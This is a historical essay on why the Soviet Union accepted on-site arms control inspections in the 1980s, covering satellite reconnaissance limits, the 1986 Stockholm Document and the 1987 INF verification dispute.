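In 1985, just before arms talks opened in Geneva, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that satellites could detect objects as small as four inches and identify those at least four feet across. But clouds and the long Arctic night could keep the cameras from seeing the ground, and American analysts did not spot a ten-storey radar near Krasnoyarsk until 1983, several years into its construction. Soviet engineers also encoded the radio signals from missile tests, which could prevent the Americans from telling a new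 missile from a modified old one. That distinction mattered under SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range weapons.

Better cameras would not have solved some of the other problems. A photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries. A missile on a truck can move at night and park under a roof. A conventional cruise missile with a range of 300 miles looks the same from above as a nuclear one with a range of 3,000. Nobody could count the missiles or chemical shells in a warehouse without going in. Purpose is also hard to judge from photographs, since a division driving to an exercise looks much like one driving to war.

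These limits outlasted the Cold War. The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, so each side had to rely on national technical means such as satellites. In 2013 the Americans began to suspect that Russia was breaking the treaty with a new missile, and the two governments were still arguing about it in 2018. *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that a prompt inspection would have made it hard for Moscow to deny a violation.

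### The cost of one more observer

Admitting an inspector harms a state militarily only to the extent that he learns something useful that its rival doesn't already know. If satellites have shown the rival everything at a site, a visit does no harm, but it is also pointless, because inspectors are useful only where satellites fall short. So the explanation has to distinguish what an inspector learns about whether the state is keeping the treaty, which does an honest state no harm, from the other information he picks up along the way, which does the harm.

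Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build this distinction into a mathematical model of bargaining between two states. Let *m* be the chance that one state detects cheating by the other in a given period. Inspectors raise *m*, but they may also gather information that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. An agreement has to satisfy two conditions:

- *m* must be high enough to make cheating a bad bet. Call this minimum *m*₁.
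- The inspected state must not open itself so far that its rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Call this maximum *m*₂.

If satellites alone can bring *m* up to *m*₁, the two states can reach an agreement without inspectors. Otherwise they need inspectors and can agree only if *m*₁ is no greater than *m*₂. If inspectors would learn nothing except whether the other side was complying, that condition would not apply, and an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

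The most inspection a state will accept depends on what other secrets it keeps in the same place. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* points out that in 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. This suggests that Moscow refused inspectors at home because of what they might see there, not on principle.

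A hypothetical example illustrates how much difference satellites made. Suppose complete knowledge of a field of fixed missile silos is worth 100 points to the Americans, and so is complete knowledge of a closed missile assembly plant.

| Site | Known before the visit | Visit adds: compliance | Visit adds: other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo field, no satellites | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Silo field, satellites of 1985 | 85 | 10 | 5 |
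| Assembly plant, inspector inside | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Assembly plant, inspector at the gate | 20 | 25 | 5 |

Without satellites, an inspector's visit to a silo field would have revealed its position, which is what an attacker most needs to know. By 1985 the Americans already knew the position and number of the Soviet silos and roughly how strong they were. An inspector could find out how many warheads a missile carried, which the treaty covered, but little else.

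Satellites could photograph the assembly plant's roofs, railway lines and closed containers. An inspector on the production line could also see how Soviet engineers built the missiles that the treaty allowed, how many they finished in a month and how often something went wrong. Satellites had revealed very little of this, so letting inspectors inside would still have exposed secrets. Keeping them at the gate protected most of those secrets but made it slightly harder to be certain of compliance.

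So satellites can explain why Moscow might open its bases, but the main reason it might open a factory has to be the rules of inspection. Coe and Vaynman explain the INF Treaty this way. They argue that both sides saw inspection as too dangerous in the early 1980s and changed their minds partly because American engineers found a way to check missiles leaving a plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Yet in April 1987 Gorbachev offered access to the factories themselves. Coe and Vaynman think some Soviet proposals were probably bluffs, but working papers from before Reykjavik show that Soviet officials were seriously considering inspections of missile plants.

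The calculation also treats an inspector as equivalent to another satellite camera. Sometimes photographs make a visit more valuable, because an inspector who has studied them knows which building to ask about. In those cases, better satellites mean that a country reveals more by letting him in.

### What secrecy still protected

Secrecy can also hide weakness. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when the country had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. His son Sergei recalled in American Heritage (1999) that he grew up afraid the enemy would strike if the Soviet Union "showed the least weakness". In the memoirs excerpted in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*, Khrushchev recalls worrying that planes or satellites could easily find the launch pad of the first intercontinental missile, and looking for ways to hide the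 missiles underground. By late 1961 Corona's pictures had shown American analysts how few missiles he had.

Britain had a similar motive between the two world wars. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Coe and Vaynman give this as a reason Britain resisted inspection of land and air forces, although it signed treaties limiting large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards.

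In the 1980s the Soviet Union had plenty of missiles, but satellite photographs did not show the condition of its army, such as whether its parked tanks would start. A 1951 CIA study listed the "collateral" information that inspectors would gather, including standards of training and equipment maintenance. It predicted that the United States would gain more of this information than the Soviet Union, because Soviet society was more closed.

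Akhromeyev raised this sort of worry in August 1986, when he objected that inspectors in Europe would see how disorganised the Soviet divisions were. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that the opposition to inspection was basically "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that threatened Soviet commanders' positions, rather than ones the Americans could have used in a war. This distinction seems too sharp, because an enemy who knows that a division is badly trained can plan around it. Shevardnadze was also arguing against the generals at the time and had reason to make their motives look petty.

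Secrecy protected the Soviet regime at home as well. The CIA's *Eroding the Soviet Culture* describes the "culture of secrecy" as an advantage to Stalin personally and to the regime. In a secret 1963 paper on why Moscow refused inspectors, American officials put the military reason first, since access might help the United States choose targets. They added that Soviet leaders had a "fundamental objection" to having an authority they did not control on their own territory.

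Iraq in the 1990s is a more extreme case of a regime protecting itself. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The places they most needed to see included his palaces and the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also guarded him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The Soviet leadership had much less to fear from inspectors, because Americans inspecting missile bases would not learn how to overthrow it.

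Satellites hardly affected secrecy at home, since the pictures went to Washington and Soviet citizens never saw them. Secrecy at home lost much of its value because of glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of allowing more open discussion of the country's problems. He was already telling Soviet citizens about many of their government's failures, so foreigners had less left to expose. But glasnost was his own choice, so this part of the decline in secrecy's value cannot independently explain why he accepted inspectors.

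### Why not ten years earlier?

Most of the American capabilities described above existed by the end of 1976. The superpowers had signed the first SALT agreements in May 1972, and McDonald and Widlake write that Gambit's record and Hexagon's expected performance played a significant part in the American decision to sign. Richard Helms, then head of the CIA, worried that satellites might miss "Potemkin village" deceptions. But if what satellites had shown the Americans had been enough to make inspection acceptable, Brezhnev could have accepted it a decade before Gorbachev did.

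One reply is that the Americans had stopped asking for inspections by the time of SALT. In 1964 they had proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and some American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors in their own plants. Washington later dropped the demand because the SALT talks dealt with silos and submarines, not the missiles inside them. This fits the model, in which good enough satellites make inspectors unnecessary.

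By 1985 the Soviet Union was putting intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers, and both superpowers were building small cruise missiles that could carry nuclear or conventional warheads. John Tower, the chief American negotiator on long-range weapons, told the Los Angeles Times that satellites were no longer enough and that verification would have to include "some intrusive forms". On this account, since the 1970s the Soviet Union had had little to lose by admitting inspectors, but arms control did not need them until the 1980s.

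This helps explain why inspection came with the INF Treaty and START. But mobile missiles also made one kind of secrecy more valuable, because a missile on a truck is safe only while the enemy does not know where it is. The two governments eventually told each other where their nuclear bases were, as Baker points out. They could accept the risk partly because inspectors can be sure of what is at a base only while they are there, and a launcher can drive away after they leave.

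The reply works less well where inspection had long been needed. The Americans had wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors since around 1960, and many of those sites would have been far from any military base. But in the 1977–80 test-ban talks, Moscow insisted on the right to refuse a visit. A defender of the explanation could say that the Americans would have decided which tremors looked suspicious, and might have chosen ones near places they wanted to see.

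Stockholm is harder to explain this way. Telling an exercise from an attack had been a problem since the start of the Cold War, and no new weapon had made it urgent in 1986. Satellites could already count the vehicles taking part. Foreign officers on the ground would mainly add a close view of the troops, which Akhromeyev did not want them to have.

The change in the mid-1980s was probably in how much harm the Soviets expected from inspections. Savel'yev and Detinov, whom Coe and Vaynman cite, report that several Soviet agencies studied the question and concluded that earlier fears had been exaggerated. Much of the evidence for that conclusion had existed for years, but the officials best placed to compare what inspectors would see with what the Americans already knew worked for the Defence Ministry and the KGB, which had the most to lose from inspections.

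## The Stockholm decision of 1986: who made it and what forced it

In the summer of 1986 the Soviet Defence Ministry and the KGB lost an argument against letting foreign officers inspect Soviet military exercises. Western governments had put the same demand to three Soviet leaders, so the case is a fair test of whether any leader under the same pressures would have accepted inspection. Those governments first made the demand in January 1984, in the last weeks of Andropov's life, and repeated it throughout Chernenko's year in office. Gorbachev also resisted it for more than a year.

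### The deadlock

The demand for inspections came up at the Conference on Disarmament in Europe, which opened in Stockholm on 17 January 1984. The 35 participants were the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania. They had already agreed to negotiate verifiable confidence-building measures covering all of Europe. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* follows the talks using British, French and American archives. NATO wanted states to exchange information about their forces, announce exercises, invite observers and accept inspections. The Warsaw Pact wanted a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, a treaty renouncing force, and nuclear-free zones.

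An exercise in 1981 shows why NATO wanted more than promises. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked states to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops, but in the Soviet Union this applied only to a strip 250 kilometres deep along the European frontier. In September 1981, during the crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union held an unannounced exercise with 100,000 troops. When the United States complained, Soviet officials said the exercise had taken place outside the strip. The episode appears in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986), the record of a hearing in the US Congress.

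Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet ambassador to the conference, tried early on to interest the General Staff in greater openness by arguing to Marshal Ogarkov, Akhromeyev's predecessor, that it would expose NATO's aggressive policies. *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (Lundin 2019) quotes Grinevsky's account of Ogarkov's response. Ogarkov unfolded a map of a recent exercise, on which five black arrows ran into West Germany. He said that the army trained for attack and would not wait for the enemy to strike first, as it had in 1941. He added that the shaded areas along the border showed where it would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes.

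Grinevsky told this story long afterwards, and it flatters him, since he later won the argument. But it gives a plausible military reason for the Soviet refusal, because an army that plans to strike first has more to lose when foreigners can check what its exercises are for.

In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted some progress to announce at their Geneva summit, so their ambassadors agreed on an outline for the final document and dropped the proposals that had no chance. Inspection remained in dispute. Gorbachev offered it in his plan of 15 January 1986, but Soviet diplomats in Stockholm said the offer covered only disarmament and that inspection was not "appropriate" for confidence-building measures. The American ambassador, Robert Barry, reported this in written answers after a congressional hearing in March and predicted that Moscow would give in.

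Relations between the superpowers then worsened. American aircraft bombed Libya in April, and Moscow cancelled a meeting of foreign ministers planned for May. At the end of May the British ambassador to the conference reported that most diplomats put the chance of an agreement at 50 per cent or less.

### A Western compromise without inspectors

Britain and West Germany decided to rescue the talks. In May, at a meeting in Berne, the Americans had vetoed a compromise on contacts between people in East and West. The West German government had badly wanted that compromise for divided German families. The Europeans feared another veto in Stockholm.

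On 17 June British officials drafted a package that included concessions on inspection. West Germany finished its own on 25 June, which gave up the exchange of information about forces and offered stronger rights for observers in place of inspection. Giving up inspection was a large concession, because observers attend exercises that the host has announced, while inspectors can go where another government suspects an unannounced one. Without inspectors, other governments would have had only satellites to detect a hidden exercise.

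The two governments merged their drafts. The United States and France agreed to the merged text in principle on 7 July, the rest of NATO endorsed it by mid-July, and the British and West German ambassadors handed it to Grinevsky. According to Kosaka, the text still did not provide for inspection.

Moscow could not be sure that Washington would settle for this. Barry had said from the start that he would refuse a "mini-package" of unverifiable measures, and he later told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that after Berne everyone believed him.

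### The Politburo session of 26 June

On 26 June, the day after Bonn finished its draft and before the Western package reached Moscow, Gorbachev brought Grinevsky into a Politburo session to discuss the conference. It was highly unusual for an ambassador to attend. Akhromeyev opposed on-site inspection, but Gorbachev backed Grinevsky, and Soviet diplomats soon began to hint that they would accept inspection.

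Kosaka takes this account from the memoir that Grinevsky wrote with the American negotiator Lynn Hansen, and from Hotta's article on Soviet diplomacy at Stockholm. Grinevsky gives himself the leading role, so the details deserve some caution. The outcome is easier to trust, because the Soviet position did change that summer. Lundin, then a junior diplomat working on disarmament in the Swedish Foreign Ministry, also remembers that the Soviet leadership gave its marshals harsh instructions to accept inspection.

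Gorbachev's remarks two weeks earlier suggest a motive. On 13 June, according to notes published by the Gorbachev Foundation, he told the Politburo that Europe offered Moscow large reserves and that work there also influenced the United States. With the American talks stalled, an agreement in Stockholm was the quickest result he could get.

The June session did not persuade Akhromeyev, who was still objecting in August that inspectors would see how disorganised Soviet divisions were. Yet he went to Stockholm and announced on 29 August that the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection. Gorbachev may have wanted the chief opponent to make the announcement because officers could then hardly blame the diplomats. Akhromeyev disliked the policy but may also have preferred to explain it in his own words.

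Hotta gives Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky joint credit for the decision, and in a doctoral thesis also traces the coup of August 1991 to the discontent of the officers who lost this argument. The link seems weak, because Sokolov and Chebrikov, who ran the Defence Ministry and the KGB in 1986, had both left those posts by 1991, and their successors had many newer grievances. The examiners of Hotta's thesis approved it in 2025 but complained that it left the balance of power between the Foreign Ministry, the Defence Ministry and the KGB unclear.

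### What Moscow agreed to

The delegates stopped the conference clock on the last official day and finished a few days late, so the document is dated 19 September. Shevardnadze later wrote that the document had crossed a historic threshold, in a passage cited in Kosaka's 2026 report on the Helsinki process. The table compares the document's rules with those of 1975.

| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
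|---|---|---|
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the European frontier | Everything west of the Urals |
| Advance notice of exercises | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary | Host must invite them from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal |

States had to give notice of sea or parachute landings involving at least 3,000 troops. They could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed it in a calendar by November of the previous year, and exercises of more than 75,000 needed a further year's warning. Alerts that surprised the troops themselves were exempt. The West had asked for this exception so that its armies could practise responding to a sudden attack, and Barry admitted that it was a loophole.

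An inspection worked as follows:

1. A government that doubted another's compliance named an area to inspect and gave its reasons. The area could be no larger than an army-level exercise required.
2. The host had to agree within 24 hours. It could dispute the reasons, but this could not delay the inspection.
3. Within 36 hours of the request, a team of up to four inspectors could enter the country.
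4. The team had 48 hours in the area, on the ground, in the air or both, with its own maps, cameras and binoculars.
5. The inspecting government sent a report to all the other participants.

Inspectors had no right to enter military installations, ships, aircraft or vehicles, so they could count the tanks in a field but not look inside them. The host country could close other sensitive places, but had to keep these as few as possible. The inspections were mandatory but not very intrusive, and the General Staff had kept much of what it wanted to protect off limits.

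The zone ran from the Atlantic to the Urals, which left out Siberia and North America. The Soviet Union therefore opened much of its own territory to inspection, while the United States opened only its forces in Europe. The document was politically binding but not a treaty. Barry thought that if inspectors proved a violation, other governments could suspend their own obligations.

### Quotas and aircraft

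After Akhromeyev's announcement, the negotiators still had to decide how many inspections to allow. The Warsaw Pact wanted a passive quota, which would limit the number each state received. NATO wanted an active quota, which would limit the number each state could demand. The Warsaw Pact had seven members and NATO sixteen, so with a quota of one per state, the Pact would have received at most seven inspections a year under the passive system, while NATO could have demanded sixteen under the active one.

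British and Soviet diplomats settled on the passive system, with a limit of three inspections a year in each state, because the West thought one or two too few. This allowed at most 21 inspections a year in the Warsaw Pact and 42 in NATO, since the United States and Canada lay outside the zone. No state had to accept more than one a year from the same country, so the Americans could inspect the Soviet Union only once a year. In theory, a state's allies could use up its quota with friendly inspections. In an annex that referred guardedly to alliances, the governments promised not to get round the inspection system, apparently to prevent this.

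The dispute over whose aircraft inspectors would use lasted into the final week. The Soviet side wanted them to fly in the host's aircraft, because foreign aircraft might carry spying equipment. The Americans first wanted to use their own and then proposed aircraft from neutral countries. On 17 September the *New York Times* reported that Washington was ready to accept Soviet aircraft. Barry called the leak damaging but doubted that it was why he failed to get neutral aircraft, since the Soviet side was already stalling until the deadline.

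West German diplomats found wording that both sides could sign, under which the inspecting and host states would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement". In practice this let the host insist on its own aircraft. To make that tolerable, the document gave inspectors a continuous view of the ground, the choice of route, speed and altitude, and the right to check the navigation instruments at any time.

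The last dispute was over how large an exercise had to be to require notice. NATO first proposed 6,000 troops and raised that to 10,000 in its summer package, and the two sides then agreed on 13,000. Western officers told the Los Angeles Times that they expected notice of about 80 Warsaw Pact exercises a year, with 10 to 15 large enough for observers.

### The first year

The rules took effect on 1 January 1987. At the end of August, an American team made the first inspection of the Soviet army, at an exercise near Minsk.

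Observers also began attending the largest exercises in West Germany that year, and Lundin was among them. He noticed that Western commanders worried about having the observers there. Some of the Soviet and East German officers had never been to a Western country or met a Western soldier. Lundin recalls an East German colonel asking a West German tank soldier where he came from. The soldier answered "drüben" ("over there", meaning the East), and there was silence.

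He also writes that militaries in several countries had resisted inspection, so the Soviet General Staff was less unusual than Western accounts often suggest. In his view, the inspections were too few to guard against a surprise attack and were useful mainly for showing that governments intended to keep their word.

### Who deserves the credit?

Each side claimed credit for the result. In early 1987 the Czechoslovak general Brychta, in *K výsledkům a realizaci dokumentů stockholmské konference*, mainly credited the long efforts of the Warsaw Pact states. Barry credited NATO's unity and pointed out that most of the document came from Western proposals, which is hard to dispute. Kosaka gives much of the credit to the West Europeans, but acknowledges that working largely in London and Paris archives makes their role more prominent. The West Europeans did keep the talks alive while the superpowers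 were quarrelling, but their package left out inspection, so it cannot explain why Moscow accepted inspection.

American pressure is a more likely cause. The United States could block any agreement, the conference had a fixed end date, and another East–West meeting was due in Vienna in November. Barry thought Moscow's main aim was to keep the conference going as a forum on European security, which Soviet governments had wanted since the 1950s. If he was right, another Soviet leader might also have accepted inspections as the deadline approached.

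By late July 1986, however, Moscow had a NATO paper that left out inspection, and the chief of the Soviet General Staff opposed inspection. A more orthodox leader could have taken the easier course of accepting the paper and leaving Washington to veto it in front of its allies. The Europeans feared such a veto, and in September the British foreign minister, Geoffrey Howe, told Shultz that they could not risk another Berne. Soviet diplomats had spent years trying to separate the United States from Western Europe, and this was a good chance to do it. Gorbachev accepted inspection instead, which suggests that the pressure better explains why Moscow wanted an agreement than why it conceded inspection.

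### The five explanations against the calendar

Economic pressure explains the decision poorly, since Gorbachev backed inspection well before the state's finances collapsed, and the agreement cut no forces. A defender of the economic explanation could argue that Stockholm opened the way to talks on cutting them. In late July Alexander Bessmertnykh, a deputy foreign minister, told the Americans that Moscow was willing to move on to the conference's second stage, which would deal with cuts to conventional forces. Those cuts could save a great deal of money, but a treaty on them was four years away, and in October 1986 Gorbachev was still telling colleagues to leave the defence budget alone.

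The explanation that secrecy was losing its value has a different problem. NATO had asked for yearly information on the size and location of each state's forces, and according to the Los Angeles Times the major intelligence services already knew most of it. Moscow refused to provide this information and would not even identify the divisions taking part in exercises, yet it accepted inspectors, who could see things that satellites could not. If Soviet officials had mainly been calculating what secrecy was still worth, one would expect them to have released the information and refused the inspectors. Bargaining may explain some of this, because the British and West German package had already dropped the request for information.

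Gromyko had left the Foreign Ministry eleven months before the Politburo session, and his removal did not by itself change the Soviet position. Grinevsky had already represented Moscow at the conference under Gromyko. Under Shevardnadze, negotiators had more freedom, and by June 1986 Grinevsky had a minister who would support him. But Akhromeyev, Sokolov and Chebrikov were still in office, so the new people could win only if Gorbachev intervened.

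Chernobyl came exactly two months before the session, but Hotta does not think it was decisive. Gorbachev may have been influenced more by the failure of his January offer, which had produced nothing in Stockholm because his own diplomats were interpreting it so narrowly. New thinking, which valued reassurance for its own sake, gave him a reason to be dissatisfied with this. Together, the failed offer and new thinking fit the date best, though neither explains why he acted in June and not at the Party Congress in February.

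### The missing records

A full record of the 26 June session would help most, because it would show what Akhromeyev objected to, whether anyone mentioned money or Chernobyl, and whether Gorbachev argued with the marshal or simply overruled him. Official notes of the next week's session survive, and the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* reproduces excerpts from a working copy marked as the only one.

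Some of the evidence may no longer exist. In *Reform?*, a polemical chapter from the Bukovsky Archive, the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky accuses Gorbachev's associates of destroying whatever party records they could after the 1991 coup, and the Russian authorities of withholding others. Hotta used Foreign Ministry papers, but access to Russian archives remains limited.

The General Staff's files, which are still closed, should contain the papers that Akhromeyev's officers prepared for the session and the instructions he took to Stockholm. If those papers show that the officers revised their estimate of what inspectors would learn, the explanation that the Soviet Union accepted inspections because secrecy was losing its value would look much stronger. If they contain only objections followed by an order, the decision was Gorbachev's.

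## Washington's 1987 demand for inspections anywhere, and its withdrawal

Six months after the Stockholm agreement, the United States asked Moscow to allow inspections of suspect sites "anywhere, anytime", which was much harder to grant than the Stockholm terms. By the end of August 1987 Washington had dropped the demand. If the Americans meant it, the Soviet shift toward accepting inspections that spring looks like a concession to pressure. American firmness explains less of the shift if Washington had counted on a refusal and Gorbachev was willing to accept.

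### The March package

The American delegation in Geneva presented a draft treaty on 4 March 1987 and its verification rules on 12 March. The American arms control agency's staff history of the talks, which Staples (1988) circulated in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, lists the main provisions. Each side would hand over detailed data on its missiles. Inspectors would check the data, watch the missiles being destroyed and continuously monitor the other side's declared facilities. They could also visit suspect sites at short notice.

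An official told the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, that neither side could refuse such a visit. Each country would station about 200 inspectors in the other, at six to fourteen facilities. In principle the Soviet Union could ask to see CIA headquarters, but the official expected it not to, because the Americans would respond by asking to see the KGB's, and Moscow had more to lose.

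The draft treaty let each side keep 100 warheads on these missiles outside Europe, which made cheating harder to spot than under a complete ban, where a single missile would prove a violation. Factories could keep making missiles for the permitted force and crews could keep training with them, so inspectors would have had to count missiles to find any extra ones.

The demand was also narrower than the phrase "anywhere, anytime" suggests. By June the American text covered only government-owned or government-operated sites where missiles might be, and a quota limited the number of visits. The ownership condition favoured the United States, since the Soviet state owned practically every Soviet factory while private companies built many American weapons.

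### Backers and doubters

Some of the firmest support for the demand came from the Pentagon. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, said that the United States, as the more open society, had more to learn from inspections than the Soviet Union did. In the Los Angeles Times article *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987), a Pentagon verification expert said, "We're not afraid of the Soviets saying yes." Several years earlier, the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Pentagon, had already paid for Baker, Hart and Doherty's *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*.

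The administration also had a political reason for the demand. It had spent six years accusing Moscow of breaking treaties, and Reagan had attacked SALT II for its weak verification, so he could hardly ask the Senate to approve a treaty that relied on satellites alone.

Others doubted that inspections were worth the trouble. In August 1985, a note to the heads of the CIA questioned why anyone would want arms limits so sweeping that they needed on-site inspection, given how secretive the Soviet Union was. Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said that American inspectors could open many secret doors in the Soviet Union without ever being sure they had found all the weapons, while Soviet inspectors opened secret doors in the United States. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that satellites or eavesdropping would prompt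 each visit, and that if the inspectors found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence.

Shultz was also uneasy. That March he said verification was easy to talk about, but "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter".

### How far Moscow moved

In December 1986 Soviet negotiators accepted the principles of verification but were reluctant to discuss details, even of how inspectors would watch missiles being destroyed. In March 1987 they asked many questions about the American draft and revealed almost nothing about their own position. Gorbachev was bolder in private, telling American visitors that they might find the Soviet side "more demanding" than the American one. On 14 April he offered Shultz inspections that went beyond the American plan.

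The Soviet draft treaty followed on 27 April. The next day the negotiator Alexei Obukhov presented its inspection provisions at a news conference. *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal*, in the Los Angeles Times, called the provisions sweeping. According to the agency's history, the draft included most of the American measures in some form but omitted visits to suspect sites. It also asked for more than the Americans had in some areas, including access for Soviet inspectors to training sites, test ranges, private factories and American bases in other countries.

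The Soviet delegation in Geneva could not explain key parts of its position, even as Moscow was telling the public that its plan was the more intrusive one because it would open any American base or weapons plant in the world. The negotiators began to reveal the details only between 16 June and 2 July. By July, according to the Federation of American Scientists, they had agreed in principle to exchange data, to let inspectors watch the destruction of missiles, and to admit them to declared stocks and facilities.

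On 22 July Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban on all the missiles the treaty covered. At the same time, Soviet officials listed "artificial obstacles" that the Americans still had to remove, including the verification procedures.

Accounts differ on how far Moscow moved toward the American terms. The National Security Archive writes that Moscow accepted the American proposal for inspections at "any time and place", to the Americans' surprise. The Los Angeles Times said in a 1987 editorial that Soviet negotiators had never accepted the American terms. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, dismissed Moscow's new language as propaganda and said its delegation in Geneva did not match it.

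The agency's history is closer to the editorial's account. It records no Soviet agreement to the American clause on suspect sites. Washington prepared the history for the Senate while the treaty was under consideration there, and so had reason to present the Americans as the side that had pushed for verification, but the Soviet draft it describes is hard to reconcile with full acceptance. Gorbachev had accepted intrusive inspection in principle, and his negotiators had answered the American clause with a rival demand. That demand was more than propaganda, since the Soviet draft would also have opened Soviet test ranges and factories, but Moscow never agreed to the American demand for inspections anywhere.

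### The August retreat

On 5 August, Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, said that the intelligence agencies were divided over a plan for inspections at two hours' notice. He said that some of them wanted exemptions and that allies also had questions (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *In Focus*, 1987).

Reagan approved a narrower proposal on the weekend of 22–23 August, and his negotiators were to present it in Geneva on the 25th. Officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, that the main reason was opposition from intelligence agencies and European allies. They called the Soviet acceptance of a total ban a secondary reason. The objectors wanted to protect different things:

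- **Intelligence and nuclear agencies.** The CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency (which intercepts foreign communications) and the Department of Energy (which builds nuclear warheads) wanted no challenge inspections where Soviet visitors might see intelligence equipment or warhead technology.
- **The Pentagon and its contractors.** One Pentagon official told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors "tramping through" a missile plant owned by the contractor Martin Marietta had driven his colleagues "up the wall". Neither report names the Joint Chiefs of Staff or any company as an objector.
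- **Allies.** Britain and West Germany did not want Soviet inspectors searching for American missiles near their own sensitive bases. West German objections had already helped to delay the March package.

Private property was another difficulty. Senator Dale Bumpers thought Congress would have to pass a law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants, but Pentagon officials doubted that a law was needed.

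Under the new plan, short-notice visits would continue at missile sites until the missiles were gone. After that, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Prospects brighten for superpower arms accord*, inspectors could make such visits to only a few facilities in the United States and the Soviet Union. Washington also dropped its plan to station inspectors permanently outside missile plants.

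That last demand soon came back. In October, Soviet officials said that the first stages of the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside. According to the agency's history, Moscow then revived the American idea and proposed portal monitoring at Votkinsk. The Los Angeles Times' *Accord Believed Near on Missile Plant Inspection* instead reported that the Americans had pressed for it and that the Soviets had countered by asking to inspect American cruise missile plants. Either way, Moscow agreed in the autumn to a measure that Washington had abandoned in August, but the proposal to inspect undeclared suspect sites did not return.

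### The same retreat over chemical weapons

The 1984 American draft of a worldwide ban on chemical weapons had contained a similar demand, which Moscow rejected. On 6 August 1987 Shevardnadze told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the Soviet Union now accepted mandatory challenge inspections. Time reported that this offer prompted the Americans to ease their demands in the missile talks, but it can at most have hurried them, because Carlucci had described the opposition in Washington to those demands the day before.

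The Americans then had to think about protecting their own secrets. In a speech on 15 December 1987, Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, welcomed the Soviet agreement in principle. He said the two governments would now concentrate on several problems, including how to protect sensitive information unrelated to chemical weapons during an inspection. The speech appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

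Negotiators eventually settled on a solution called managed access. The inspected state must admit the team but may control what it sees. The state can cover equipment, remove papers, switch off computers or restrict the analysis of samples to banned chemicals. If it closes off part of a site, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing forbidden is there. The Americans moved towards this approach in the following years, and it became part of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

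Managed access makes inspection less of a burden for an honest state, because inspectors can check its compliance without learning much else. But it gives a dishonest state an excuse to hide things, and inspectors have to judge whether a cover is hiding a trade secret or a nerve agent. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for INF inspectors' access to the missile bases and support sites that the two sides had listed.

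### Bluff, total ban or bargaining

Time reported that some hard-liners had hoped the demand would force Moscow to reject a treaty, while the FBI, the CIA and some allies feared that Moscow would agree. Few officials in March had expected the Soviet Union to accept the whole package. This supports the idea that the demand was a bluff, but Time did not name the hard-liners, and officials could have made the demand sincerely without expecting Moscow to accept it.

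Perle's later conduct could support either view, that he meant the demand or that he never wanted the treaty. In a White House memorandum of 19 November, *Telephone Conservation with Richard Perle, 11/18*, Dawson (1987) reports that Perle, who had by then left the government, might not be able to support the treaty because Washington was giving way on verification, "the most crucial issue".

Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association offered a simpler explanation. He told Time that nobody had "thought seriously" about what would happen if Soviet inspectors used the same rights in the United States. His group often criticised the administration, but the order of events supports him. Moscow had refused intrusive inspection for so long that American officials had had little reason to work out how it would affect them.

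The administration said that a total ban had made the demand unnecessary. This explanation had some basis, since American negotiators had told Moscow in April, and again before July, that verification would be simpler if the Soviet Union gave up its last 100 warheads. Officials could therefore fairly deny in August that they were retreating on a whim.

A total ban is a better reason for dropping the factory monitors than for dropping visits to suspect sites. A ban does not get rid of missiles a government has already hidden, and Carlucci admitted that nobody knew how many there were. Nitze replied that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing.

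The administration's explanation also fits poorly with the chemical weapons talks. The Americans had wanted a total ban there from the start, yet they still asked for access to any facility. They began to worry about protecting their secrets after Moscow had agreed in principle to let inspectors in.

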